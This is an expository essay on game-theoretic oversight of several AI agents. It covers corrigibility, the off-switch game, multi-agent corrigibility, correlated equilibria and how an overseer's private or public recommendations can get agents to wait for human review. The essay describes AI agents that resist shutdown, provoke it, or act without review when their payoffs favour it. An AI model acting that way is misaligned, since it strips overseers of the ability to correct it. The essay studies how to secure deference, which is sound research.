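# Human overseers who recommend deferential actions to several AI agents: what recommendations can and cannot achieve

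## Several agents, one overseer, and recommendations that cannot be enforced

A person or institution responsible for several AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions with little supervision) may be unable to force any of them to stop. The overseer can still send each agent a recommendation, such as to hold an action until a human has reviewed it, and each agent then decides whether to comply. Game theorists call such an overseer a mediator, and since the 1970s they have worked out which recommendations self-interested players will follow. Research on whether AI agents will accept human correction is newer and mostly concerns one agent at a time. Together, these two areas of research raise the question of when a mediator can get a whole group of agents to accept review.

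*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models oversight without enforcement to represent settings where forced intervention is too burdensome or infeasible. At each step, an agent chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human cannot override an agent that did not ask, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

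The usual name for that willingness is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals give a rational agent some reason to resist. Under their definition, the system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

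Formal work has concentrated on shutdown, the crudest correction. Suppose designers give an agent one goal to pursue until somebody presses a shutdown button, and a fixed reward for shutting down after that. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too low, the agent gains by preventing the press, and if it is too high, the agent gains by provoking one, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. They knew of no utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) that met all their requirements.

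Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried something else: they made the agent unsure of what the human wants. Their robot is considering a single action, which has some utility U for the human. The robot does not know U exactly, but its own aim is to maximize the human's utility. It has three options:

- **Act:** take the action without review, which yields U.
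- **Off:** shut down, which yields 0.
- **Wait:** show the proposed action to the human, who either allows it (yielding U) or switches the robot off (yielding 0).

Waiting for the human's decision can be worth more than acting or shutting down. Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth 0.8 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the human knows the true value and never errs, waiting is worth 2.4 on average, because she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The argument depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If her decision were unrelated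 to U, waiting would only be a gamble between acting and shutting down, and its average value could not exceed that of the better option.

Real overseers make mistakes, so the model needs a human who is sometimes wrong. The standard choice is a human who approves the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). The parameter β measures her unreliability. Near zero she almost always decides correctly, while at very large values she is tossing a coin, and in between her errors fall mainly where little is at stake. Let the robot's belief about U be a normal (Gaussian) distribution. For this case Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold. The agent is willing to wait if and only if

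|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

where μ is the utility the agent expects from the action, |μ| is the size of that number regardless of sign, and σ is the standard deviation of the agent's belief, a measure of its uncertainty. The right-hand side is σ² divided by 2β.

With σ = 1 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 from its action waits, and one that expects 0.6 goes ahead. An agent that expects −0.6 shuts itself down without asking, which also counts as incorrigible on this definition because it bypasses the human's judgement. Doubling σ quadruples the threshold, and doubling β halves it.

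The proof for positive μ only requires comparing waiting with acting. The expected gain from waiting rather than acting is the average of −U/(1 + e^(U/β)) over the agent's belief. This expression equals an odd function of U multiplied by e^(−U/2β). Multiplying a normal distribution by this exponential rescales it and lowers its mean by σ²/2β. The positive and negative parts of the average therefore cancel exactly when μ = σ²/2β, and acting is better when μ is larger.

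Uncertainty may not be enough to make an agent defer outside the model. Soares and colleagues had doubted that it would be, and their example is an agent that aims to maximize people's internal satisfaction but does not know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would be willing to find out, but it would still resist anyone trying to stop it from drugging people. Because it is unsure only about which drug to use and is certain of the wrong criterion, it does not treat a human objection as evidence that the plan is bad. The off-switch game avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent is uncertain about the right thing. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove only that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human is imperfectly rational, and the Gaussian threshold confirms that a little uncertainty may not be enough.

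Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that an agent produces less value when it is less sure of itself than its evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose among. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that knows things the human does not will sometimes avoid shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. A later proposal, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), relies on specially built reward functions to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of that game.

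### When there is more than one agent

With two agents, how much one gains by waiting can depend on what the other does. The basic tool for analyzing this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of independently chosen strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is pure if each agent plays a single action, and mixed if at least one randomizes.

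*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent can take one of two actions or ask the human to choose between them, and the game counts as corrigible when its only Nash equilibrium is for both to ask. When the agents could not interfere with each other, they asked more as the human became more rational. But when they were unsure whether they were in a harmonic game, a game like rock-paper-scissors in which each player's best move depends entirely on the other's, there were parameter ranges in which an agent became *less* inclined to ask as the human became more rational.

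Agrawal and colleagues work with a richer model. Each agent has its own action and the same three options as before (wait, act, off), and all the agents choose at the same moment. The true payoff is common to everybody, but the agents may hold different beliefs about it, so they can expect different things from the same outcome. A group is corrigible, on their definition, if

1. all agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium, and
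2. in every pure Nash equilibrium, each agent weakly prefers waiting (does at least as well by waiting as by acting or shutting down).

This definition is looser than that of Dable-Heath and colleagues, which requires a single equilibrium. It allows other pure equilibria as long as the agents in them would do just as well by waiting, and an earlier version of the paper adds the rule that an indifferent agent waits. The definition does not cover mixed equilibria.

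An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. Agrawal and colleagues mainly argue that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. They illustrate this with two games. The first is a cyber crisis between two nations, where it is an equilibrium for both agents to wait and also for both to act. The second is a decision about two advertising campaigns, where the only pure equilibrium is for both agents to act.

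An important exception arises when the utility of both agents acting is the sum of what each action would yield alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an individually corrigible agent then still weakly prefers waiting, whatever the other agent does. Both agents waiting is an equilibrium, and it is the only pure equilibrium if each agent's individual preference for waiting is strict. When both agents wait, the human picks among four outcomes (both act, only the first acts, only the second acts, neither acts), each with a probability proportional to e raised to its utility over β. Sums in the exponent become products, so her four-way choice splits into two separate yes-or-no decisions, one for each agent. The other agent's action therefore adds the same amount to the value of acting, waiting and shutting down, and does not affect which of them is best. The theorem does not require normal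 distributions and extends to any number of agents, and individual corrigibility is both necessary and sufficient for group corrigibility.

Small departures from additivity can undo this. Suppose the two actions help each other slightly, so that the joint utility is the sum plus 0.15, with σ and β still equal to 1. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action waits when alone, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If the other agent acts, its own action contributes 0.55 on average, so it prefers to act. With two such agents, both acting is an equilibrium and the group is incorrigible. In general, an agent facing another that acts should apply the single-agent test to its marginal contribution, the difference its action makes to the joint result.

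Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the additive case is "knife-edge" and that collective failure is the norm. "Knife-edge" is a fair description of the theorem, because its guarantee no longer holds for all individually corrigible agents once the extra 0.15 is added. But it is too strong for every group. An agent that expects 0.1 from its action still waits after the same bonus, because 0.25 is well under the threshold. The evidence that failure is the norm comes from checks on other ways of combining utilities (maxima, minima, weighted sums), but the plots are left for an extended version.

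### Talk, recommendations and the obedience constraint

All of these results assume that the agents cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest studying communication in future work because it might let agents coordinate on equilibria in which they wait, but they warn that any communication mechanism needs careful design to prevent strategic misrepresentation.

The agents might talk among themselves. Game theorists call this cheap talk when the messages do not reduce the sender's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be verified. An agent can announce that it will wait and then act anyway, so its announcement matters only if the others have reason to believe it.

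A mediator can do something different. The classic demonstration is a game from Robert Aumann's 1974 paper "Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies", which Forges and Ray (2024) revisit fifty years later in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
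|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The best Nash equilibrium gives each player 14/3, or about 4.67. Suppose a mediator draws one of three cells with equal probability (top-left, top-right or bottom-left) and privately tells each player only their own part. A row player who hears "top" knows that the column player is equally likely to have heard "left" or "right". Obeying then pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, while switching to bottom pays 3.5 and switching to middle pays 1.5. A row player who hears "bottom" knows that the column player has heard "left", and gets 7 by obeying, the highest payoff in the game. The same reasoning applies to the column player, so both obey and each averages 5, more than in any Nash equilibrium. The recommendations must be private because a row player who could see that the draw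 was top-left would gain by switching to bottom, which pays 7 instead of 6.

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint recommendations that every player is willing to follow in this way. Write p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the probability that the mediator recommends action aᵢ to player i and the combination a₋ᵢ to everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The distribution must satisfy, for every player i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative bᵢ,

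Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where both sums run over all the combinations a₋ᵢ. This is the obedience constraint. In words: when the mediator recommends an action to a player, that player must do at least as well by taking it as by taking any other, averaging over what the others have probably heard, given this recommendation, and assuming that they obey. Every Nash equilibrium passes the test, so a mediator never has fewer outcomes to work with than the players have without one. And because the constraints are linear in the probabilities, an overseer who wants the rule under which agents wait most often can find it by linear programming, a routine kind of optimization.

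In Aumann's original version, a device draws A, B or C, the row player learns only whether it was A, the column player learns only whether it was C, and each chooses an action without receiving a recommendation. The version in which the messages are recommended actions is called the canonical form. Any distribution of outcomes that players can reach with some arrangement of private signals can also be reached with recommendations that they obey. Forges and Ray point out that this result is not in Aumann's 1974 article, though other authors were already calling it well known in 1978. In 1987 Aumann used it to give correlated equilibrium a new foundation, showing that players will produce such an equilibrium if they have the same prior probabilities and common knowledge that each of them maximizes expected utility.

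### Obeying, waiting, and what the theory assumes

Obeying a recommendation is different from waiting for review. An overseer may recommend "act" to one agent and "wait" to another, just as Aumann's mediator can recommend different actions to different players. An agent told to act obeys by acting, but no human reviews its action. If it waits instead, it defers to the human but disobeys the recommendation. Agents may therefore obey every recommendation and still rarely defer. The overseer's main concern is how often a rule can recommend waiting without violating any agent's obedience constraint.

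This use of mediators in off-switch games is an application of correlated equilibrium theory. Agrawal and colleagues analyse only Nash equilibria, and the literature on correlated equilibrium is about players in general. The application rests on assumptions that a real deployment might not meet, one of which is that the overseer commits to the recommendation rule in advance. In Aumann's game, the mediator would be tempted to recommend top-left every time, because that cell has the highest total payoff. But a row player who expected this would hear "top", infer that the column player had been told "left", and play bottom.

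The agents must also know the rule, because they need its probabilities to work out what their own recommendation implies about the others'. They may disagree about what their actions are worth, as they do in the model of Agrawal and colleagues, so long as they agree on the mediator's probabilities. Aumann's 1974 framework allowed them to disagree about those too. The agents must also respond to incentives, following a recommendation only when it is in their interest. The obedience constraint would be unnecessary for an agent trained to comply regardless, while an agent that ignores payoffs or probabilities might disobey even when the constraint holds.

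## A crisis game in which a public recommendation is enough

An overseer's task is easiest when the agents already prefer the outcome the overseer would recommend and might fail to reach it only because they distrust each other. Agrawal and colleagues describe such a game, a cyber crisis, in an earlier version of their paper. Two nations have each deployed an AI system to monitor cyber threats, and both systems detect early signs that a flaw in the global submarine cable network is putting critical infrastructure at risk. The available responses are powerful but risky. If one system delays, the other nation may first impose a solution that suits its own interests.

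| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **Agent 1 off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1's payoff is listed first. Each agent gets 6 if both wait, which allows coordinated diplomacy, and 3 if both act, because their responses interfere with each other. If only one acts, it secures its own nation's infrastructure and gets 4, while the other gets 2. Agrawal and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the game. Unlike the agents in their formal model, the two nations partly compete.

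Shutting down always yields 0, so only waiting and acting matter. If both agents wait, an agent that switched to acting would get 4 instead of 6. If both act, an agent that switched to waiting would get 2 instead of 3, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. There is no other pure equilibrium, because when one agent acts and the other waits, either one would gain by switching to the other's action.

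Which option is better depends on what an agent expects of its counterpart. Let q be the probability it gives to the other agent waiting. Then

- waiting is worth 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q, and
- acting is worth 4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + q.

Waiting is better when q is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 the agent is indifferent, so there is a third, mixed equilibrium in which each agent waits with probability 1/3 and gets an average payoff of about 3.33.

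Agrawal and colleagues say that strategic competition leads both systems to act, but their matrix supports only the weaker claim that both *may* act. Acting makes sense for an agent only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its counterpart will act. It could be that sure if, as in their story, its developers built in conservative assumptions about adversaries. But the failure would then result from the agents' expectations, which an overseer may be able to change without changing the payoffs.

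The story has no such overseer, since each nation has its own humans and neither group has authority over both systems. The discussion below assumes a single body that both agents listen to, such as a joint crisis centre that the two governments set up in advance. This body would only have to issue recommendations, and each nation's officials could still review proposed actions. In the published version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues replace the crisis with the advertising game, which has one human manager, and expect settings with several principals (the people or institutions that agents work for) to be harder.

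### A recommendation that both agents hear

Suppose the joint centre always recommends that both agents wait. An agent that assumes the other will obey expects 6 from waiting, 4 from acting and 0 from shutting down, so the obedience constraint holds by a margin of 2.

Private messages would add nothing here. The recommendation never varies, so an agent that knows the rule already knows what the other has heard. A more elaborate scheme could not do better, because both agents always wait and each gets 6, the highest payoff possible. Unlike the mediator in Aumann's 1974 game, the centre has no reason to depart from its rule.

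However, "everyone act" passes the same test, since an agent that expects the other to act gets 3 by obeying and 2 by waiting. The obedience constraint shows that a recommendation can hold once the agents expect each other to follow it, but doesn't establish why they would expect this. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that rational players can always treat messages that don't directly affect payoffs as meaningless. Both agents could ignore the centre and act, and neither would be making a mistake given what the other was doing. Farrell and Rabin find this kind of equilibrium absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to mislead each other, because people normally start from the literal meaning of a message and then ask whether it is credible.

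The announcement doesn't change the payoffs or reveal anything about the cables, so it can only work by raising q. Suppose a quite suspicious agent initially thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other will wait, and so would act. After the announcement, it thinks the other will comply with the centre with probability r and will otherwise behave as before. Its new estimate of the chance that the other waits is r + 0.2(1 − r). If r is above 1/6, this estimate exceeds 1/3 and the agent will wait.

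The other agent is making the same calculation, which is a reason to announce the recommendation publicly. An agent told privately to wait may wonder whether the other agent received the recommendation too. When both can see that both have heard it, each also knows that the other has a reason to expect it to wait.

Conventions can also coordinate people. In Thomas Schelling's example, people have agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to say where, and Grand Central Station is the obvious place. Farrell and Rabin, who discuss the example, call such obvious choices focal points. They argue that talk usually coordinates people better, because an existing focal point rarely suits the problem at hand. Two systems facing an unfamiliar crisis might have no convention that favours waiting, or might have one that favours acting, but the centre can name the right outcome for that crisis.

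### Why the agents' own promises are suspect

Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) gives a reason to doubt that the agents could do without the centre by telling each other that they will wait. His example is a version of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can catch rabbits alone. If both hunt stag, they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits, they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8.

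Each hunter wants the other to hunt stag, because even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts stag. Each will therefore promise to hunt stag whatever he intends. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of such a promise. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will wait" is self-committing in the crisis game, because an agent that is believed gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting. It is not self-signaling, because an agent that has already decided to act gets 4 instead of 3 if the other waits, so it also wants to be believed. Aumann's objection therefore applies to the two cyber-defence systems as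 much as to his hunters.

Farrell and Rabin find the argument forceful but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. In the crisis game, an agent that expected the other to act on its promise would do better to keep it. It would therefore lie, as Aumann imagines, only if it had fixed its plan beforehand or doubted that the other would believe it. Joseph Farrell had made a related point in 1988. He thought Aumann's criticism was compelling if players choose their move before their message, but much less clearly right if the message comes first.

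Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran an experiment with 252 people, mostly students, in Barcelona. In each pair, one person could send a written note saying which of two actions they intended to take. The experiment tested both orders, with senders writing the note either before or after choosing their action. The games had Aumann's structure, with 90 points each for the efficient outcome and 70 each for the safe one. A player who tried for the efficient outcome when the other played safe got 50, 10 or 0 points, depending on the version. When senders wrote the note before choosing their action, pairs reached the efficient outcome 86% of the time. Without notes, they reached it 13% to 21% of the time.

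The participants did not simply feel bound by what they had written. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays more whatever the other player does, 79% of senders announced cooperation, but only about one in ten of those who announced it then cooperated. When senders in the stag hunt had to choose their action before writing the note, behaviour moved closer to Aumann's prediction, and the results were not dramatically different from those without communication.

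Other evidence is less favourable to promises. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players send messages in a game with Aumann's structure. According to Charness, who summarizes their figures, players announced the efficient action 81% of the time and took it 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not send messages. Even when both had announced it, they took it only half the time. In a comparison game where the safe action paid the same whatever the other player did, they took the efficient action 96% of the time after both had announced it. The gap suggests that people discount promises for the reason Aumann gave, though not completely.

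Promises helped more in one of these two experiments than in the other, and the risk involved does not explain the difference. In the harshest of Charness's three games, as in the game of Clark and colleagues, the efficient action has the higher expected payoff only if the other player takes it with probability above 7/8. The experiments differed in other ways, including whether one player or both could send messages.

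The crisis game is much easier than any of these. Its threshold is 1/3, while the lowest in Charness's experiment was 2/3. An equilibrium of a symmetric two-action game is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to take either action. In the experiments, the risk-dominant action was the safe one, and people mostly ended up taking it when they could not send messages. In the crisis game, the risk-dominant action is waiting. Even without communication, Charness's participants took the efficient action 40% of the time in the mildest version, and an agent in the crisis game that expected its counterpart to wait 40% of the time would wait too. People might behave differently with the crisis payoffs, and language models might behave differently from people.

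Part of Aumann's objection does not apply to an overseer's announcement, because the joint centre has no move of its own in the game and so has no plan to misrepresent. But a centre that wants both agents to wait will say so whatever the agents intend, so its announcement is no better evidence of their intentions than their own promises would be. The announcement has to work by giving the agents a common cue. Each agent must think the other is likely enough to follow it, and a record of past compliance would help, as would knowing how the other agent was trained. By Aumann's reasoning, asking each agent to confirm that it will comply would add little, because an agent that planned to act would also confirm. Charness's results on timing suggest that the centre should speak before the agents have settled on a plan.

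### Ruling out the equilibrium in which both act

Even when the announcement succeeds, both agents acting is still an equilibrium, so the group is still incorrigible under the definition of Agrawal and colleagues. In a crisis where one failure could be disastrous, an overseer may want the agents to wait even in the worst equilibrium.

Farhadi and Chli (2026) study this harder demand in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*. Their agents choose whether to cooperate, and cooperating becomes more attractive as more of the others do it. A designer who knows more than the agents can influence them only through information. When there are several equilibria, Farhadi and Chli assume that the agents play the one with the fewest cooperators. The crisis game has the same incentive structure if cooperating means waiting, because waiting instead of acting lowers an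 agent's payoff by 1 if the other acts and raises it by 2 if the other waits.

The condition they use, *sequential obedience*, builds on work by Stephen Morris and colleagues. The designer invites agents to cooperate in some order, and each invited agent must do at least as well by complying as by refusing, even if it expects only those invited earlier to comply. Agents without an invitation must have no incentive to cooperate. In one of their examples, three agents each gain 0.5 by cooperating if the other two do, so inviting all of them satisfies ordinary obedience. But an agent that cooperates alone loses 1, so if the invitations always go out in the same order, the first agent refuses and the condition fails.

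The same happens in the crisis game if the centre always invites agent 1 first. Agent 1 must assume that agent 2 will act, so it expects 2 from waiting and 3 from acting. It therefore acts, and the recommendation fails at the first step. Agent 2 would have waited if agent 1 had, because it would then have got 6 by waiting and 4 by acting.

The centre could try to hide the order by inviting the agents privately and at random. Each agent then thinks it is equally likely to be first, in which case it loses 1 by waiting, or second, in which case it gains 2. The average gain of 0.5 satisfies the inequality for sequential obedience, but both agents may still act. Nothing in the crisis matrix is uncertain except the agents' behaviour, so if both ignore all messages and act, neither can gain by waiting alone. Farhadi and Chli avoid this problem by assuming a possible state of the world, absent from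 this matrix, in which cooperating is better whatever the others do.

Private invitations can work where the same recommendation made publicly could fail. In a vaccination example from Farhadi and Chli, three agents are equally likely to be in a favourable state, where vaccinating alone gains 0.4, or an unfavourable one, where it loses 1. The best robust policy privately invites all three to vaccinate, in random order, always in the favourable state and with probability 0.684 in the unfavourable one. If the designer announced the same recommendation publicly, the agents would put the chance of the favourable state at about 0.595. Vaccinating alone would then lose 0.167 on average, so nobody vaccinating would be an equilibrium. An agent invited privately knows that others may already have agreed, and this possibility is just enough to offset the expected loss.

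A similar scheme could work for the cyber crisis if there were even a small chance of an alarm for which waiting was better whatever the other agent did. Call this a benign alarm, and suppose that only the centre can recognize it. The centre sends each agent a private number along with the recommendation to wait:

1. If the alarm is benign, both agents receive 1.
2. Otherwise the centre draws a whole number k, sends k to one agent chosen at random, and sends k + 1 to the other. It spreads the draws over so many numbers that k is rarely 1, and makes each number slightly less likely than the one before.

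An agent that receives 1 is almost certainly facing a benign alarm, so it waits. An agent that receives 2 knows that the other has either 1 or 3, and that 1 is slightly more likely. It therefore expects the other to wait with probability above 1/2. It needs only 1/3, so it also waits. The same argument applies to an agent that receives 3, and so on, so both agents wait in every equilibrium. Privacy matters a great deal here, although it did not help with the ordinary obedience constraint. But the scheme relies on demanding reasoning, since an agent that receives 50 has to follow a chain of fifty steps and trust that the other would follow a similar one.

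A simpler method is to change the payoffs by promising an agent a payment t if it waits while the other acts. Against an acting opponent, waiting then yields 2 + t, while acting yields 3. A payment of 1 makes the agent indifferent in that case, and anything above 1 makes waiting strictly better whatever the other does. Only one agent needs the promise. Once agent 1 is certain to wait, agent 2 gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits too, and both waiting is the only equilibrium. The overseer never has to pay, because agent 2 does not act.

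The payment should also stay below 4. If it were larger, agent 1 would get more than 6 when agent 2 acted, and would have a reason to provoke agent 2. For an AI agent, the payment could be a change to its reward, or a guarantee that limits the damage its side suffers if the other agent acts. The agent has to value what the overseer offers and believe that the overseer would deliver it.

The payment would be unnecessary if agent 2 could see agent 1 wait before choosing. Agent 2 would then prefer to wait as well, and agent 1, anticipating this, would expect 6 from waiting and 3 from acting. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that moving in turn might let the first agent credibly signal its willingness to wait. In this game it would, provided agent 1 could not reverse its decision after agent 2 had chosen.

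## A game in which private recommendations produce more deference than talk

In the cyber crisis, an agent that trusted its counterpart to wait had no reason to act. The overseer's task is harder when each agent wants to avoid a collision but would also take advantage of an agent that waits. Suppose two agents maintain the same database, and each has a change ready. If both submit their changes for review, the reviewer fits them together and each agent gets 6. If only one acts, applying its change without review, it gets 7, and the other has to work around that change and gets 2. If both act, the changes corrupt each other and each agent gets 0.

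| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent 1 acts** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs come from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), where they illustrate Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The database is only an interpretation, since Aumann was not writing about AI agents. Removing the middle row and middle column from the 1974 game gives the same matrix. If shutting down always had a payoff of 0, as in the cyber crisis, no agent would choose it, so only waiting and acting matter.

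Both agents waiting is not a Nash equilibrium, because either could switch to acting and get 7 instead of 6. The group is therefore incorrigible under Agrawal and colleagues' definition, and a standing public recommendation to wait fails even if each agent expects the other to follow it. In each of the two pure equilibria, one agent acts and the other waits.

### Why the overseer must sometimes recommend "act"

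The overseer can do better by drawing a joint recommendation at random and telling each agent only its own part. Write w for the probability that it tells both agents to wait, a₁ for the probability that it tells only agent 1 to act, a₂ for the probability that it tells only agent 2 to act, and b for the probability that it tells both to act. There are four obedience constraints:

- Agent 1, told to wait: 6w + 2a₂ ≥ 7w, which simplifies to 2a₂ ≥ w.
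- Agent 2, told to wait: 6w + 2a₁ ≥ 7w, or 2a₁ ≥ w.
- Agent 1, told to act: 7a₁ ≥ 6a₁ + 2b, or a₁ ≥ 2b.
- Agent 2, told to act: 7a₂ ≥ 6a₂ + 2b, or a₂ ≥ 2b.

Adding the first two inequalities gives a₁ + a₂ ≥ w. The four probabilities sum to 1, so w cannot exceed 1/2. The overseer reaches this maximum by telling both agents to wait in half of all plays, only agent 1 to act in a quarter of plays, and only agent 2 to act in the remaining quarter. The agents never both act, and each gets 6 × 1/2 + 7 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 5.25 on average.

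Under this rule, an agent told to wait does so because the other might be acting. It puts the chance that the other was also told to wait at 2/3. If it acted, it would gain 1 in that case and lose 2 otherwise, for an average of zero, so it is just willing to obey. If the overseer told both agents to wait 60% of the time and each one alone 20% of the time, that chance would rise to 3/4 and the agent would act. To get both agents to wait some of the time, the overseer has to let each of them go unreviewed at other times.

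Asking the agents to commit to the rule before they hear their recommendations would not get the overseer more deference. Forges and Ray describe this arrangement, in which each player either commits to the mediator's draw or chooses an action alone. A distribution that players accept this way is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In some games, this arrangement allows outcomes that ordinary recommendations cannot support, but Forges and Ray note that both allow the same outcomes when every player has only two actions. In the review game, an agent that refused to commit would act every time. This would differ from following the rule only when the rule would have told it to wait, so the overseer faces the same inequality as before.

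### What two agents can reach by talking

Without an overseer, the agents can randomize independently. If the other agent waits with probability q, an agent's expected payoff is 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q from waiting and 7q from acting. These are equal at q = 2/3, so there is a mixed equilibrium in which each agent waits two-thirds of the time. Both wait with probability 4/9, and both act with probability 1/9. Each agent's expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67.

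If the agents can only talk, the probability that both wait cannot exceed 4/9. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, explain that a conversation between two players cannot imitate a mediator because both know every message they exchange. Each agent can still toss a private coin before choosing, but only the shared transcript can link one agent's choice to the other's. For neither to gain by deviating, their choices after any transcript must therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The game has three Nash equilibria, in which the probabilities that both agents wait are 0, 0 and 4/9. The conversation can randomize among them, but the resulting probability is an average of these three numbers, so it cannot exceed the largest.

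Since the agents can both wait with probability 4/9 without talking, talk adds nothing to joint waiting and might reduce it. For example, they could use a *jointly controlled lottery*, in which both announce a random bit at the same time. If the bits match, agent 1 acts, and otherwise agent 2 does. Neither agent can bias the result, and both will respect it because each outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The lottery prevents collisions, but the agents never both wait.

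With the payoffs above, each agent averages only 4.5 from the lottery, less than in the mixed equilibrium, but agents with slightly different payoffs would prefer the lottery. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) uses a version of Chicken in which each agent gets 4 if both wait, and if only one acts, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. The lottery then gives each agent an average of 3.5, compared with about 3.33 in the mixed equilibrium. Agents with these payoffs and a way to talk might well settle on taking turns, and the overseer would then see less joint waiting than if they had never talked.

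Blume also shows that the limit on talk holds only if the players understand each other perfectly. In his example, a physician and a lawyer run the lottery in their own jargon, and each has a 1/3 chance of not following the other's. A player who doesn't follow can't tell who won, and waits. As a result, both players wait, only the first acts, or only the second acts, each with probability 1/3. This is the distribution from Aumann's 1974 game, which talk without misunderstandings could not produce. In the review game, it would give each agent a higher payoff than the mixed equilibrium does, but both would wait 1/3 of the time instead of 4/9. Agents can therefore be better off under a rule that gives the overseer less joint review.

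In this one-round scheme, both agents wait exactly as often as a given agent fails to understand. If that happened more than a third of the time, a confused agent would prefer to act, so more confusion would not help. Blume's more elaborate conversations reach every correlated equilibrium of Chicken, including the overseer's best rule. Vida and Forges mention other ways around the limit, such as cryptography between players with limited computing power, or physical urns and envelopes. Larger groups can also hold private side conversations, which two agents cannot do.

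### How much the overseer adds

Other versions of the game need only two numbers. Let g be the *temptation*, the amount an agent gains by acting instead of waiting when the other waits. Let ℓ be the *collision loss*, the amount it loses by acting instead of waiting when the other acts. In the review game, g is 1 and ℓ is 2. An agent told to wait now obeys if ℓ times the probability that only the other acts is at least g times the probability that both wait. Repeating the earlier steps gives these ceilings on the probability that both agents wait:

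- with private recommendations, ℓ/(ℓ + 2g);
- with talk or silence, (ℓ/(ℓ + g))².

| g/ℓ | Both wait, private recommendations | Both wait, talk or silence | Both act, mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The overseer's best rule is the mixed equilibrium without the cases in which both agents act. In the review game, those cases have probability 1/9. Removing them leaves probabilities of 4/9, 2/9 and 2/9, and dividing these by the remaining 8/9 gives the best rule's probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

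The extra joint waiting is modest. The gap between the two ceilings peaks at about nine percentage points, when g is about 1.6 times ℓ. When temptation is high, both ceilings are low, and the overseer helps mostly by stopping the agents from acting at the same time. Two agents could also prevent collisions with a lottery, but only by giving up joint waiting.

Forges and Ray give a formula for the correlated equilibrium that maximizes the players' combined payoff in Chicken. In the notation used here, each agent acts alone with probability g/(ℓ + 2g), which matches the overseer's best rule. The formula applies when the combined payoff is higher if both agents wait than if one acts, as in the review game, where the totals are 12 and 9. The agents then have no collective reason to prefer a different rule. If the combined payoff were higher when one agent acted, they would do better by taking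 turns, and the overseer's aim would conflict with theirs.

### Keeping recommendations private

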